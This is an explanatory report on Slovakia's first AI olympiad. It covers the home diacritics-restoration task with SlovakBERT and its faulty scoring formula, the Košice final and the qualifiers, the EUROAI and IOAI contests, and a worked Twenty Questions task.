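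Slovak Wikipedia articles are already written with accents, so a short program can turn them into labelled examples. It uses a table of 17 letters to replace á and ä with a, č with c and so on. The stripped sentence becomes the input and the original becomes the answer. Restoring accents is harder than removing them, because each accented letter has only one plain counterpart but a plain letter may stand for two or three different letters. An evening's work can produce more examples this way than a class could write in a year, whereas in the food task students had to invent every dish.

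Most of the work was getting clean sentences. Students downloaded a copy of the whole Slovak Wikipedia, removed the formatting codes, templates, references and information boxes, and split the rest into sentences. NIVaM recommended sentences of 50 to 2,000 characters and suggested holding back a tenth of the pairs to check the model during development.

Mistakes in the articles carry over into the answers. If an author forgot an accent, the pair trains the model to leave it out. A Czech quotation trains it on Czech spelling, and Macošek's counts for "stat" include 14 cases of "stát", the Czech word for "state". NIVaM warned about foreign quotations, formulas and tables, but its replacement table covers only Slovak letters, so a Czech ř stays in the supposedly unaccented input.

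Náplava, Straka and colleagues from Charles University in Prague dealt with these problems more thoroughly in their 2018 paper, *Diacritics Restoration Using Neural Networks*. They removed the accent from every letter whose official Unicode name contains the word "with", such as "r with caron". They also threw out web sentences with suspiciously few accents, and put all the sentences from any one Wikipedia article in either the training or the test data, so that a stock phrase from the article would not appear in both.

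In an experiment on Czech, Náplava and colleagues trained a network from scratch on 50,000 sentences, and it beat a lookup table built from over eight million. The network kept improving with more data, up to about five million sentences. SlovakBERT, the model that students had to use, has already learned a lot of Slovak and should need far fewer examples, but using more than the minimum of 10,000 pairs would probably still have helped.

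The marking scheme did little to encourage this. Students got 10 points for a working program and 10 for reaching 10,000 pairs. Clean data and documentation were worth 5 points together, and reproducible code was worth another 5. NIVaM made reproducibility harder by linking to the Wikipedia copy of 20 November 2025 in one place and to the "latest" copy in another. Students who followed the second link in different weeks could have got different data.

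Wikipedia also differs from text messages. An encyclopedia rarely contains words that friends write to each other, such as "môžeš" (you can) or "ďakujem" (thank you). Náplava and colleagues' best Slovene system got 0.26% of words wrong on Wikipedia and 0.70% on Twitter, even though its training data included tweets. NIVaM did not name the source of its test sentences. If the sentences came from Wikipedia, students were training on the right kind of text, but they could also have looked up the answers in the copy they had downloaded.

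### Part 2: SlovakBERT without further training

For 20 points, students had to restore accents using SlovakBERT without changing any of its parameters. Pikuliak, Grivalský and colleagues trained the model on 19.35 GB of text, most of it from Slovak websites (*SlovakBERT*, 2021). Training took about 248 hours on four powerful graphics processors. A computer with a mid-range graphics card might need years, according to KInIT's *Introducing the first public large neural Slovak language model*, so students could not realistically have trained such a model at home.

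SlovakBERT learned by masked prediction. The training program hid some of the tokens in a sentence, and the model calculated a probability for every token that could fill each gap. Training then adjusted the model's 125 million parameters to make the hidden tokens more likely. This needs no human labelling either, because the hidden tokens are the answers.

The model first represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. Twelve successive layers then update every list, using the tokens before and after it. By the last layer, the list at the gap depends on the whole sentence. A final step turns that list into a probability for each of the 50,264 tokens in the model's vocabulary.

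*SlovakBERT (base-sized model)*, a guide by Gerulata Technologies, which trained the model, includes an example sentence with a missing verb, "Deti sa … na ihrisku" (The children … at the playground). The model assigns a probability of 63.6% to "hrali" (played), 14.7% to "hrajú" (are playing), 4.2% to "stretli" (met) and 1.9% to "učia" (are learning).

If a program hides the second word of "Mama ma rada oblieka", the model may well give a higher probability to "ju" (her) or "ho" (him), which fit the sentence just as well. To restore the accent, the program has to compare only the spellings that become "ma" when stripped of accents, namely "ma", "má" and "mä", and keep the most probable one.

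The number of candidates grows quickly with word length. "Pytat" (to ask, correctly "pýtať") has 24 possible spellings and "ucitelka" (teacher, correctly "učiteľka") has 288. Most of them are not words, so it makes sense to rank only spellings that occur in the Wikipedia data, although a word missing from that data then has no correct candidate.

The neighbouring words have also lost their accents. SlovakBERT was trained on mostly accented text, so its predictions are likely to be worse on a stripped sentence. A program can first fill in the words that have only one possible spelling, then return to the ambiguous ones once more of the surrounding words have been restored. NIVaM similarly suggested starting from the unaccented text and improving it over several passes.

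### When a word is several tokens

Pikuliak and colleagues found that SlovakBERT uses an average of 1.43 tokens per word on ordinary Slovak text. NIVaM warned students that "krásny" (beautiful) might split into "krá" and "sny". The unaccented "krasny" may split in a different place and into more pieces, because the vocabulary comes from accented text.

Each gap holds exactly one token and "krásny" takes two, so a program that replaces "krasny" with a single gap can never restore the accented word. It has to use two gaps, which makes the candidates hard to compare. Suppose, with invented figures, that one candidate is a single token with a probability of 0.20, and another has two tokens, with a probability of 0.30 for the first and 0.50 for the second given the first. The two-token candidate's probability is 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, so the one-token candidate ranks higher.

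But multiplying token probabilities puts words with more tokens at a disadvantage. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean, which for the two-token word is the square root of 0.15, or about 0.39. The two-token word then scores higher than the one-token word, which stays at 0.20. Neither method is right in general, because 0.20 is a probability among one-token words and 0.15 is a probability among two-token words. The practical solution was to try both methods on the validation sentences and keep the better one.

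Capital letters and quotation marks were smaller traps. SlovakBERT treats "Slovensko" and "slovensko" as different words, so a program that converts everything to lower case loses information. Gerulata Technologies advised replacing curly quotation marks with straight ones, because the training data contained no curly ones. A student who did this then had to put the original marks back.

NIVaM allowed any additional rules and corrections as long as nobody trained the model. That seems to permit a lookup table of the most frequent accented form of every word in the Part 1 data. Macošek's table got 82% of words right on text not used to build it. Náplava and colleagues built a much bigger one for Slovak, from about a billion words, and it got 96.65% right. With a good table, a program needs SlovakBERT only for words like "ma", so the table would probably handle most words in a strong Part 2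 solution.

### Part 3: fine-tuning SlovakBERT

In Part 3, worth 50 points, students trained SlovakBERT further on their own sentence pairs. They could not use any other model or any text from outside Slovak Wikipedia. These rules excluded the ready-made data for the same task in 12 languages from *Corpus for training and evaluating diacritics restoration systems* (Náplava, Straka and colleagues, 2018). They also excluded newer Slovak models trained on more text, two of which appear in *skLEP* (2025), a set of tests for Slovak language models. As in the mBERT task at the first IOAI, students competed to get the best results from the same model.

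The usual way to fine-tune such a model is to replace its final step, which produces 50,264 probabilities, with a much smaller one. The new step produces a probability for each possible label, such as "no change" or "a becomes á". Training on the sentence pairs then sets the numbers in the new step and adjusts those in the twelve older layers.

Pikuliak and colleagues did this to label each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. The most important setting was the learning rate, which controls how much the model's numbers change at each step, and 0.00001 worked well. NIVaM recommended 0.00001 to 0.00005 and three to ten passes through the data. A rate that is much too high can erase what the model has already learned about Slovak.

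When a word had several tokens, Pikuliak and colleagues labelled only the first, which is enough to mark the word as a noun. Restoring accents requires a label for every token, because an accent can be anywhere in the word.

NIVaM's sample labels also don't work for some tokens. The token "rada" has two a's, and the label "a becomes á" doesn't specify which one to change. "Pytat" needs two accents, but a token gets only one label. *Diacritics Restoration using BERT with Analysis on Czech language* (Náplava, Straka and Straková, 2021) solved both problems by using labels that list every accent to add and its position. If "pytat" were a single token, its label would be "acute on letter 2, caron on letter 5". Slovak needed 785 such instructions. The model picks the most probable one for each token. If that instruction is impossible, such as a ring on a t, the program leaves the token unchanged.

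Another option is to make a separate decision for every letter. Each decision then has at most three choices, and a word like "pýtať" needs no special treatment. Most methods for text work this way, according to *Constrained CTC Decoding for Efficient Diacritic Restoration* (2026), a paper on Arabic. Such models can be small enough to run in a web browser, like the one for Slovak, Czech, Polish and Hungarian described in *Lightweight diacritics restoration for V4 languages*. But SlovakBERT works on tokens, so students would have had to add a part that combines the model's numbers for a token with the individual letters in it. This takes more programming than labelling tokens but is probably neater.

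NIVaM also suggested generating the whole accented sentence from scratch, as translation software does. This needs a second component to write the output. SlovakBERT doesn't have one, so students would have had to train most of it themselves.

A model that generates text may also change the words. Gali and Muhammad (2026) compared seven models in *Yo-ByT5* on Yorùbá, a Nigerian language that marks tone with accents. Of the two best models, mT5-base changed, dropped or added a word in 26% of its errors, while the one Gali and Muhammad had trained themselves did so in under 1%. A third model with the same architecture as theirs did so in 60%, so the difference must come from the training. A student could guard against this by having the program strip the accents from its output, compare the result with the input, and fall back on the original words if the two differ.

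A program that labels tokens or letters can't make this kind of mistake, because it only adds accents to the letters it receives. Labeling tokens with instructions was probably the best choice for a student who had a few weeks and had to fit the work around school.

### What fitted into free Colab

NIVaM based the limits on Google Colab, a service for running programs on Google's computers through a web browser. The free version offered one T4 graphics processor, about 12 GB of memory and sessions of about 12 hours. NIVaM told anyone who needed more to make their program more efficient.

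The limits were tight by research standards. Náplava, Straka and Straková trained each of their models for about 14 days on a single processor, which would fill 28 Colab sessions. Students had to use fewer sentences, shorter ones or fewer passes. But they had the advantage of starting from SlovakBERT, which is made for Slovak alone, while the Prague researchers had started from a multilingual model.

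Students could not submit the trained model because NIVaM accepted at most 70 MB. The original SlovakBERT takes up 499 MB, according to the file list in Gerulata Technologies' *slovakbert*, and a fine-tuned copy is about as big. Students instead submitted their code and a file of predictions, and the jury would have had to repeat the training to confirm that the code had produced the predictions. Without that check, a student could have run the test sentences through KInIT's free tool or a chatbot and submitted the result. At the first IOAI, teams facing the mBERT task also had to submit the trained model.

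### The accuracy formula and its faulty example

NIVaM scored Parts 2 and 3 by the same formula and planned a separate ranking for each. If two students had the same score, the earlier submission ranked higher.

accuracy = correctly predicted letters / all letters that can take an accent

The letters that count are a, c, d, e, i, l, n, o, r, s, t, u, y and z, with or without an accent in the sentence at hand. NIVaM illustrated the formula with "Môj pes má rád kosti" (My dog likes bones), for which a program has returned "Môj pes ma rád kosti". There is one mistake, and NIVaM gave the accuracy as 5/6, or 83.3%. Its own rule leads to a different result:

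| Word | Letters that count under the rule | Letters in NIVaM's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Môj | ô | ô |
| pes | e, s | none |
| má | á | á |
| rád | r, á, d | á |
| kosti | o, s, t, i | o, i |
| not in the sentence | none | a |
| Total | 11 | 6 |

With 11 letters and one mistake, the accuracy is 10/11, or 90.9%. NIVaM left out six letters that count and included an "a" at position 8, where the sentence has a space. The sentence has six vowels, so whoever wrote the example was probably counting vowels and wrote "a" instead of the "e" in "pes".

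The slip matters to anyone who tested their own checking program on the example, because a correct program would seem wrong. A student who "fixed" the program by counting only vowels would miss mistakes in č, š, ž or ť, and could choose the worse of two models.

A bigger weakness of the formula is that a program can score highly by returning the unaccented text unchanged. Another of NIVaM's examples is "Slovensko je krajina v strednej Európe. Hlavné mesto je Bratislava." (Slovakia is a country in central Europe. The capital is Bratislava.) It has 42 letters that count, and only two of them have an accent, the ó in "Európe" and the é in "Hlavné". The program therefore gets 40 of the 42 letters right and scores 95.2%.

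These sentences are unusually easy. The friend's whole message has 62 letters that count and 13 missing accents, so leaving it unchanged scores 79%. In the sample statistics NIVaM provided for Part 1, about 8% of all characters have accents. If that is realistic and roughly 63% of characters count, as in the Bratislava example, leaving ordinary text unchanged would score about 87%.

NIVaM did not explain how it would turn accuracy into points. If it had multiplied accuracy by the maximum score for each part, a program that left text like the Bratislava example unchanged would have earned 19 of the 20 points in Part 2 and almost 48 of the 50 in Part 3.

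Nadăs and Diosan (2025) guarded against this in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Diacritic Restoration in Romanian Texts* by including an "echo" program that returned its input unchanged. It scored 0.81 out of 1, averaged over several measures. Five of the language models they tested scored lower, including Llama 2 7B at 0.25. Another of the five scored 0.77, which might have seemed decent without the echo for comparison.

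### A more telling measure

A simple improvement is to measure how many of the original errors a program removes:

share of errors removed = (errors in the unaccented text − errors in the output) / errors in the unaccented text

Leaving the text unchanged now scores 0%, a perfect result scores 100%, and a program that adds more errors than it fixes gets a negative score. In the Bratislava example, the score for the unchanged text falls from 95.2% to 0%. In the sentence about the dog, the unaccented text has three errors and the output has one, so the score is 2/3, or 67%. This is the IOAI scoring scale with the unaccented text as the baseline and a perfect result as the maximum.

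On the same test sentences, the new measure ranks students in the same order as the old one and changes only the gaps between their scores. If leaving the text unchanged gives 87% accuracy, programs with 96% and 98% accuracy look almost equal, but the first has removed 69% of the errors and the second 85%. The size of the gaps would matter once NIVaM added the points for this part to other points.

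Even this measure gives high scores to programs that ignore context. In the Slovak text on which Náplava and colleagues tested their big lookup table, 41.4% of words had accents, and the table got 3.35% of all words wrong. It therefore removed 92% of the errors in the unaccented text without looking at neighbouring words. A jury that wants to reward the use of context should take the lookup table as the baseline, or add a separate score for words with more than one common spelling, which would cover "Mama ma rada" but not "Bratislava".

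### Did the problem recently challenge professionals?

For accents, published results make it possible to check Andrejková's remark that such problems had until recently challenged professionals. The 2018 and 2021 papers from Prague used the same Slovak test sentences from Wikipedia and counted whole words:

| Method | Year | Words correct | Wrong words per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 2018 | 97.34% | 26.6 |
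| Lookup table with neighbouring words | 2018 | 98.37% | 16.3 |
| Network working on letters | 2018 | 98.84% | 11.6 |
| The same network with a language model | 2018 | 99.09% | 9.1 |
| Multilingual BERT with instructions | 2021 | 99.32% | 6.8 |

By 2018, more than seven years before the home round, professionals were getting only about one word in 110 wrong. Research on Slovak continued. *Automatic restoration of diacritics based on word n-grams for Slovak texts* (2019), for example, used short sequences of words. KInIT later turned a network trained on the Prague data into its free tool. When KInIT ran its own article through the tool, 2 of 437 words came out wrong. The article is too short to show that the tool beats the systems in the table, but the tool was clearly good enough for everyday use.

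Some of the remaining errors are acceptable answers that were counted as wrong. Náplava, Straka and Straková had people check 3,742 words that their Czech model had supposedly got wrong. In 25% of cases the model was right and the original text contained a mistake, and in another 19% both spellings made sense. If Slovak is similar, the best system in the table makes about four real mistakes per 1,000 words. Small differences at the top of a ranking may then depend mostly on typing errors in the test data.

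Restoring accents is harder in languages with less accented text to learn from. In 2026, the two best Yorùbá models in Gali and Muhammad's comparison got the accents wrong on about 10% of accented letters. A general language model with 120 billion parameters, roughly 400 times the size of Gali and Muhammad's own model, got 28% wrong. De Leon and colleagues found that existing models could not restore Tagalog accents, although small models could learn to do so from the new data.

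Nadăs and Diosan tested GPT-4o on Romanian, which has plenty of accented text, and it scored 0.96 when given three examples. They published in November 2025, but GPT-4o came out in 2024, so their results are a poor guide to the chatbots students could use during the home round.

Andrejková's remark is therefore generous as a description of research on Slovak. It describes the students' assignment more fairly, since the Prague researchers needed one to two weeks of computing for each model and SlovakBERT did not exist until 2021. UPJŠ passed on her praise for the students' work but not their scores, so it is unknown how close they came to 99%.

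## The final in Košice and the eight who qualified

Andrejková promised the 24 finalists even harder problems than the ones they had solved at home. According to the timetable UPJŠ released the day before the event, it would open at the Faculty of Science at 3 p.m. on Thursday 16 April 2026, and the contest would run from 8:30 a.m. to 2 p.m. on Friday. The organisers planned to announce the results at 5 p.m. that day in the university's historic assembly hall, together with lectures by AI experts. The programme also included discussions with university teachers. UPJŠ gave Saturday 18 April as the last day but listed nothing for it, so the students probably spent it travelling home.

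This was only a plan, and later reports confirm little of it. In August, NCDTV wrote that eight students had qualified from the final, so it did take place. NCDTV did not mention the times or whether all 24 finalists came. *Stredoškoláci zo Slovenska uspeli na olympiádach v umelej inteligencii* (2026), a report by the press agency TASR published on Teraz.sk the same month, is hardly independent confirmation, because its summary repeats a sentence from NCDTV's release almost word for word.

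### The missing tasks

The final's tasks, scoring rules and results list have not been found, nor has any description of the computers. It is therefore unknown whether students brought their own laptops, had graphics processors or internet access, or could use an AI assistant. If the organisers let students use any AI assistant they chose, the results partly depended on who had access to the best one.

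The final may have resembled the international contests. Contestants in Cluj-Napoca, Romania, had five hours a day for three tasks, or 100 minutes per task, according to RKB's *Prvý ročník Európskej olympiády v AI (EUROAI)*, a reader's report on the Czech technology site Root.cz. In Astana, Kazakhstan, they had six hours, or 120 minutes per task, for three tasks such as training a classifier or improving an existing language model, according to the same reader's *Prebehla Medzinárodná olympiáda v umelej inteligencii (IOAI) 2026 v Astane (KZ)* (2026). If the Košice final also had three tasks, contestants would have had 110 minutes for each. That number of tasks is a guess, but the jury was choosing students for those two contests and had good reason to copy their format.

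Judging by the timetable, the jury probably relied mainly on automatic scores, unlike in the food task, where ingenuity and the quality of the commentary counted. The jury had three hours between the end of the contest and the start of the evening programme, or a little longer if the lectures came before the results. With three tasks, 24 students would have handed in up to 72 solutions. Five jurors sharing them equally would have had 12 or 13 minutes for each, enough to skim a short program but not to repeat its training. A computer can compare a file of predictions with the correct answers in seconds.

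### Fitting a home task into one morning

Andrejková had promised harder problems for the final, which is a little puzzling because a full solution to the accent task could take weeks and the final lasted five and a half hours. The final's tasks must have needed much less code and been harder in some other way, perhaps because they were unfamiliar.

The accent task illustrates what an organiser would have to change. The version below is invented and was not used in the final.

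The organisers would do Part 1 themselves and hand out clean sentence pairs, since downloading and cleaning Wikipedia could take the whole morning. They would also supply SlovakBERT and a working program that fine-tunes it with a short list of labels, such as "a becomes á". This program does badly on tokens like "rada". Students would have to study its mistakes to find out why, then design better labels.

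Next, the organisers would cut the data until one training run took about 15 minutes. In 110 minutes, a student could complete at most seven runs one after another, and more likely four or five, because reading the task and changing the code also take time.

Finally, students would submit predictions for sentences whose correct versions only the jury had, and the lookup table would serve as the baseline.

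### What a supervised contest can test

With so few runs, students have to choose their experiments carefully. At home, someone who isn't sure about the learning rate can try five values overnight and keep the best. In the invented example above, that would take 75 of the 110 minutes. Students have an advantage if they know from experience which value to try first, test new code on a hundred sentences before starting a full run, and submit something simple early in case a more ambitious version never works.

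Supervision also lets the jury check that students did their own work. The jury had no reliable way to do this in the home round, which alone is a strong reason not to pick an international team from home tasks. The teams' contest in Astana was supervised too, so a student who had relied on help would have been found out there, at the project's expense.

But a supervised morning leaves out much of what makes someone good at machine learning. At home, students had to build or clean their own data, notice when a feature gave away the answer, and document their work so that others could repeat it. They also had days to start again if an approach turned out to be wrong, which a finalist who discovers the problem at 1 p.m. usually can't do. This puts slow, careful students at a disadvantage, though they may make better researchers.

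UPJŠ expected the final to test analytical skills, programming, work under time pressure and persistence, though persistence probably mattered less there than in the home round. The two rounds complemented each other fairly well, since students had to finish a long piece of work in the first and show they could do similar work alone and quickly in the second.

The bigger weakness is that the final had only one sitting. Suppose that one student is on average 10 points better than another, and that luck typically moves each student's score by 15 points on a given day (the standard deviation). If luck follows the usual bell curve, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 15 × √2, or about 21 points, and the weaker student comes out ahead 32% of the time. If their scores are averaged over two days, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 15 points and the weaker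 student comes out ahead 25% of the time. In this invented example, a second day reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Both international contests had two days. Slovakia could also have counted the home-round scores towards the final ranking, but that would have let unsupervised work back in. UPJŠ did not mention any such rule.

### How the eight places were assigned

NCDTV did not explain who decided which four students went to Astana and which four to Cluj-Napoca, or how.

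The simplest method would have been to select by rank, with the top four going to Astana and the next four to Cluj-Napoca. In an April headline, UPJŠ promised that the winners would advance to the international final, which supports this a little. The Czech olympiad chose its Astana team this way. Its finalists competed in Plzeň, either in teams in a startup track or individually in a technical track, and the top four individuals qualified for IOAI, as Hepová reported in *FAV hosted the finals of the Czech AI Olympiad* (2026). The Czech organisers published the names and detailed results on the olympiad's website, so anyone can check the selection.

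The organisers might instead have let the best students choose between IOAI and EUROAI, and one with plans for August might have preferred Romania in July. They might also have kept some EUROAI places for younger finalists, who could then try for IOAI the next year with some experience.

The third possibility is that a further camp decided the places. The final was 88 days before the start of EUROAI and 107 before IOAI, so the organisers had time for one. NCDTV wrote that it had "prepared" the Slovak delegation for Astana, which could mean training or just arranging the trip. Neither would show that a camp decided the places, and the statement that eight students advanced "from the final" suggests that the final did. Selection by camp seems to have begun only with the permanent rules.

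RKB reported that a EUROAI delegation consists of four contestants and two leaders, so Slovakia's four contestants filled all its places. At IOAI, 471 contestants from 108 countries took part, an average of 4.4 per country, so a team of four was about average.

EUROAI ended on 19 July and IOAI began on 2 August, so Slovakia could have sent the same four students to both, and they would have arrived in Astana with some international practice. The organisers split the places instead, which gave twice as many students a trip abroad. That seems sensible for a first year, when nobody in the country had any experience of these contests, although the Astana team may have scored a few points less as a result.

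The second set of four places may also have been a late addition. NCDTV's announcement in September 2025 mentioned nomination only for IOAI, and the day before the final, UPJŠ still wrote about a single international round. Alternatively, the press office may have left the second set out to keep the story simple.

The August release names only one of the eight, Jozef Steinhübl of Gymnázium Karola Štúra, a grammar school in Modra, who competed in Astana. It does not give Steinhübl's place in the final. Modra is near Bratislava, at the opposite end of the country from Košice, so at least one of the eight came from a school far from the host university, but one student is too few to show how widely the olympiad reached.

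### What the officials hoped for

UPJŠ's main aims for the olympiad were to develop talent and to motivate young people to study informatics and go into research. It presented the lectures and discussions during the final as a way to provide that motivation. It also wanted to highlight that students need to learn to create with digital technology as well as use it.

Roman Soták, the dean of the Faculty of Science, welcomed the start of systematic support for talented secondary school students, which could also bring the faculty better-prepared applicants.

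State secretary Róbert Zsembera saw the olympiad as a clear message to secondary school students that AI is worth their time, and thought Slovakia had the potential to be among the leaders in the field.

The hope of drawing students into informatics is the easiest of these to test. The most obvious measure, the number of finalists who go on to study it, will almost certainly be high whatever the olympiad achieved. Teenagers who volunteer for 96 hours of AI lessons and then spend weeks training models were likely to choose informatics anyway.

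A comparison would be better, and the pilot year provides one. The 13 students who submitted home-round solutions but missed the final had shown much the same interest as the 24 who went to Košice. If the three days there made a difference, a larger share of the 24 should choose informatics. Suppose 75% of the finalists and 60% of the others do so. The difference is 15 percentage points, but with such small groups its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is about 16 points, so one year's result could not show whether the final had an effect. Ten years of similar data would reduce the standard error to about 5 points.

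Even then, the finalists would be the stronger students, so some of the difference would not be due to the trip. The comparison also covers only the final, because any effect of the course would be the same in both groups and would not show up.

To measure the effect of the whole olympiad, the organisers could ask students at registration what they plan to study and check later what they chose. A student who switched from medicine to data analysis would be much better evidence of an effect than one who had planned on informatics since primary school. Some students change their minds without any olympiad, so the organisers would also need answers from similar students at schools that did not take part. These surveys would be inexpensive, but the organisers have to ask the first question before the course begins. It is unclear whether they did so in September 2025.

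Many Slovak faculties stop taking applications in the spring, so a lecture in mid-April probably came too late to change much for students in their last year. Any effect should be clearer among younger finalists, who will choose a faculty in 2027 or later. The Košice faculty's interest is narrower than the official aim, which a finalist would also fulfil by studying informatics in Prague or Brno instead of Košice.

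NCDTV wrote in August that young people's interest in AI was growing in Slovakia, but gave no figures. The number of entrants in the second year will partly test this, though easier entry or more publicity could also raise it. The hope for research careers will take much longer to test, because a finalist who left school in 2026 and went straight through three degrees would finish a doctorate in about 2035.

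## The international contests in Cluj-Napoca and Astana

In Košice, eight students qualified for two contests with almost the same format. At both, contestants worked alone on three tasks a day for two days, and each task was worth up to 100 points.

| | EUROAI | IOAI |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Cluj-Napoca, Romania | Astana, Kazakhstan |
| Dates in 2026 | 14–19 July | 2–8 August |
| Contestants | 94 (or 90) | 471 |
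| Countries | 24 | 108 |
| Time per contest day | 5 hours | 6 hours |
| Winning score out of 600 | 323 | 428.49 |
| Slovak medals | 1 bronze | 1 bronze |

The winning scores come from RKB's two reports on Root.cz, which link to the organisers' results lists. RKB is probably Rastislav Krivoš-Belluš, who co-wrote the April 2025 slides. The initials match, and the Astana report links to a file on a UPJŠ server under the same initials. If he wrote the reports, they are well informed but not independent of the Slovak olympiad.

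The winner in Cluj-Napoca got 54% of the points and the winner in Astana got 71%. Points at these contests can depend on the other contestants' results, so the percentages don't show that the tasks in Cluj-Napoca were harder. If IOAI kept its 2025 formula, the winner in Astana lost 171.51 points on tasks where a rival did better or where nobody came close to the organisers' solution.

### EUROAI and its two names

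Babeș-Bolyai University in Cluj-Napoca hosted the first EUROAI. Its tasks covered machine learning, deep learning, language processing and computer vision, according to Korzhumbayev's *Kazakh Students Win Gold at European AI Olympiad* (2026). The Slovak course covered much the same areas, so the Slovak team should have found them familiar. Roman Mielamud of Ukraine won with 323 points.

The contest had ties to both of the rival world olympiads. IOAI announced it on its website in December 2025, in *Central European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and promised challenges in line with IOAI standards. Agerpres's *Over 200 students from 32 countries participate in Central European Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the president of IAIO, John Shawe-Taylor, was a guest at the opening ceremony. The host, Babeș-Bolyai University, also planned to use the same online platform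 to choose Romania's teams for Cluj-Napoca and IAIO 2027, according to its *Central-Eurpean Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence*. A country could therefore treat EUROAI as practice for either world contest. It was more useful to Slovakia as practice for IOAI, because Slovakia had a team for Astana.

The December announcement used the name Central European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (CEOAI), and the university still used it when the contest opened on 15 July. Three days later, the Ukrainian Federation of Olympiad Programming called the contest the European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence and gave the older name as an alternative. In August, NCDTV used the old name in full, followed by the new abbreviation.

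The organisers do not seem to have explained the name change, but the old name no longer fit. The federation described the contest as the "younger sister" of the Central European Olympiad in Informatics (CEOI), which has nine regular member countries, including Slovakia. Contestants in Cluj-Napoca came from 24 countries. The next host, Serbia, is not a regular CEOI member, though Czechia, which will host in 2028, is.

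### How many students competed in Cluj-Napoca

RKB reported 90 contestants from "more than 20" countries, some of whom took part only online. The Ukrainian federation reported 94 contestants from 24 countries and said that Mielamud had finished first. On the opening day, Agerpres quoted the university's figure of more than 200 students from 32 countries.

The third figure is hard to reconcile with the rules. With four contestants and two leaders each, 32 full delegations would have 128 contestants and 192 people in all. The university may have counted people who had registered to take part online, or everyone involved.

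Of the other two figures, 94 is more credible. Twenty-four full teams would have 96 members, so 94 leaves only two places empty. The federation also had people at the event, two of whom joined the olympiad's board that week. Both of RKB's numbers look rounded.

Whether online contestants counted towards the medal quota affects the medal total more than whether there were 90 or 94 contestants. IOAI's announcement allowed online entries only as "unofficial" participation, and RKB wrote that half of the official contestants receive medals. Kazakhstan's four students competed online and all won medals, which may have been awarded in addition to the official quota. If, for example, 14 of the 94 contestants were unofficial, the quota would be half of 80, or 40 medals instead of 47.

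### Why IOAI moved from Abu Dhabi to Astana

IOAI had planned to hold its 2026 contest in Abu Dhabi. On 10 March, the University of Wrocław still named the United Arab Emirates as the location when it wrote about choosing the Polish teams. According to its *News* page, IOAI announced Kazakhstan as host on 21 March, less than four weeks before the Slovak final.

The organisers relocated the contest because of developments in the Middle East, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Astana Hosts Largest International AI Olympiad to Date* (2026). IOAI said it chose Kazakhstan for its safety, ease of travel, government support and experienced local team. The local host, the Competitive Programming Federation of Kazakhstan, had already staged the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university students.

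The new host had only 134 days to prepare, and on 30 June, 33 days before teams were due to arrive, the organisers still had no hotel prices (IOAI, *Community Meeting*, 2026). At an online meeting for national teams that day, they could promise only that a night would cost less than €100 per person. This must have been inconvenient for Slovakia, which was entering for the first time and on a project budget.

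### The week in Astana

RKB and NCDTV both reported 471 contestants from 108 countries. TÜBİTAK, the Turkish research council, reported 473 students from 108 countries in *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A Russian newspaper report, Тетерин's *Третий год подряд. Школьная сборная России стала чемпионом олимпиады по ИИ* (2026), gave 465 from 105. During the event, The Times of Central Asia reported more than 500, which may include students in GAITE, a version of the contest with added hints for countries new to science olympiads.

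The uncertainty over the count barely affects the number of medals, because half of 465 and half of 473 differ by only four. If the figure of 471 is right, the field grew by 52% in a year, from 310 in Beijing.

Contests on 4 and 6 August decided the individual medals. On 3 August, contestants had a practice session, the opening ceremony and the first round of a separate team challenge, in which they programmed simulated robots. The ten best teams then moved on to real robots. There was also a track for AI systems, which worked remotely on three tasks in each of two six-hour sessions, according to IOAI's *AI Model Track*. People could start or restart these systems but give them no other help.

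The first individual contest, on 4 August, built on three home tasks that students had received beforehand, while the second, on 6 August, used new tasks. IOAI scheduled the home round for 1 to 15 July, and its results did not count. Students who had worked through the home tasks properly still had an advantage in the first contest, because they had working code and some idea of what went wrong, but only general skill helped in the second. IOAI's *Call For Tasks* keeps the same arrangement for 2027.

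### A task from 2026: find the animal in 15 questions

One of the home tasks was a version of the game Twenty Questions. According to The Times of Central Asia, a program had to identify a hidden animal from about 1,400 possibilities with at most 15 yes-or-no questions. The solution below is one plausible approach, and its other figures are invented.

The worst strategy is to ask about one animal at a time. Fifteen questions such as "Is it a zebra?" and a final guess cover 16 animals, so the program succeeds in about 1% of games.

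A good question splits the remaining animals into two groups of similar size. Ten perfect halvings can separate only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 animals, but eleven can separate 2,048, which is enough for 1,400. With 15 questions, the splits can be uneven, as long as the larger group never contains more than about 60% of the remaining animals. This works even if the hidden animal is always in the larger group. At 70%, about seven animals could be left at the end.

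To choose a question, the program needs each question's answer for every animal. With 200 questions and 1,400 animals, that makes a table of 280,000 answers, far too many to fill in by hand. A language model can fill it in zero-shot. The program prompts the model with a question, such as whether a penguin has feathers, and compares the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next token.

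The program can then compare questions by counting. Suppose the table lists 350 of the 1,400 animals as mammals and 600 as living in water. Asking about mammals could leave 1,050 animals and asking about water at most 800, so water is the better first question. After the answer, the program counts again among the remaining animals.

This works as long as the answers match the table. They often won't, because many questions about animals have no clear answer. For example, a penguin feeds in water but breeds on land, so it's unclear whether it lives in water. If each answer has a 95% chance of matching the table, the chance that eleven in a row match is 0.95¹¹, or 57%. In the other 43% of games, a program that permanently crosses animals off will cross off the right one.

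It is safer to keep every animal on the list and change its probability. Suppose that answers match the table 90% of the time. After each answer, the program multiplies an animal's probability by 0.9 if the table agrees with the answer and by 0.1 if it doesn't, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. In this small example, the hidden animal is a penguin, the table has penguins living in water, and the first answer contradicts it:

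| Animal | Start | Lives in water? No | Has feathers? Yes | Can fly? No | Black and white? Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin | 25% | 5% | 9% | 45% | 88% |
| Salmon | 25% | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Golden eagle | 25% | 45% | 81% | 45% | 10% |
| Bat | 25% | 45% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

A program that crosses animals off would have eliminated the penguin at the first question and all the other animals by the third. The program with probabilities needs an extra question to recover, which is a good use for the four spare ones. A careful student would also play practice games to find out which questions get unreliable answers, and give those less weight.

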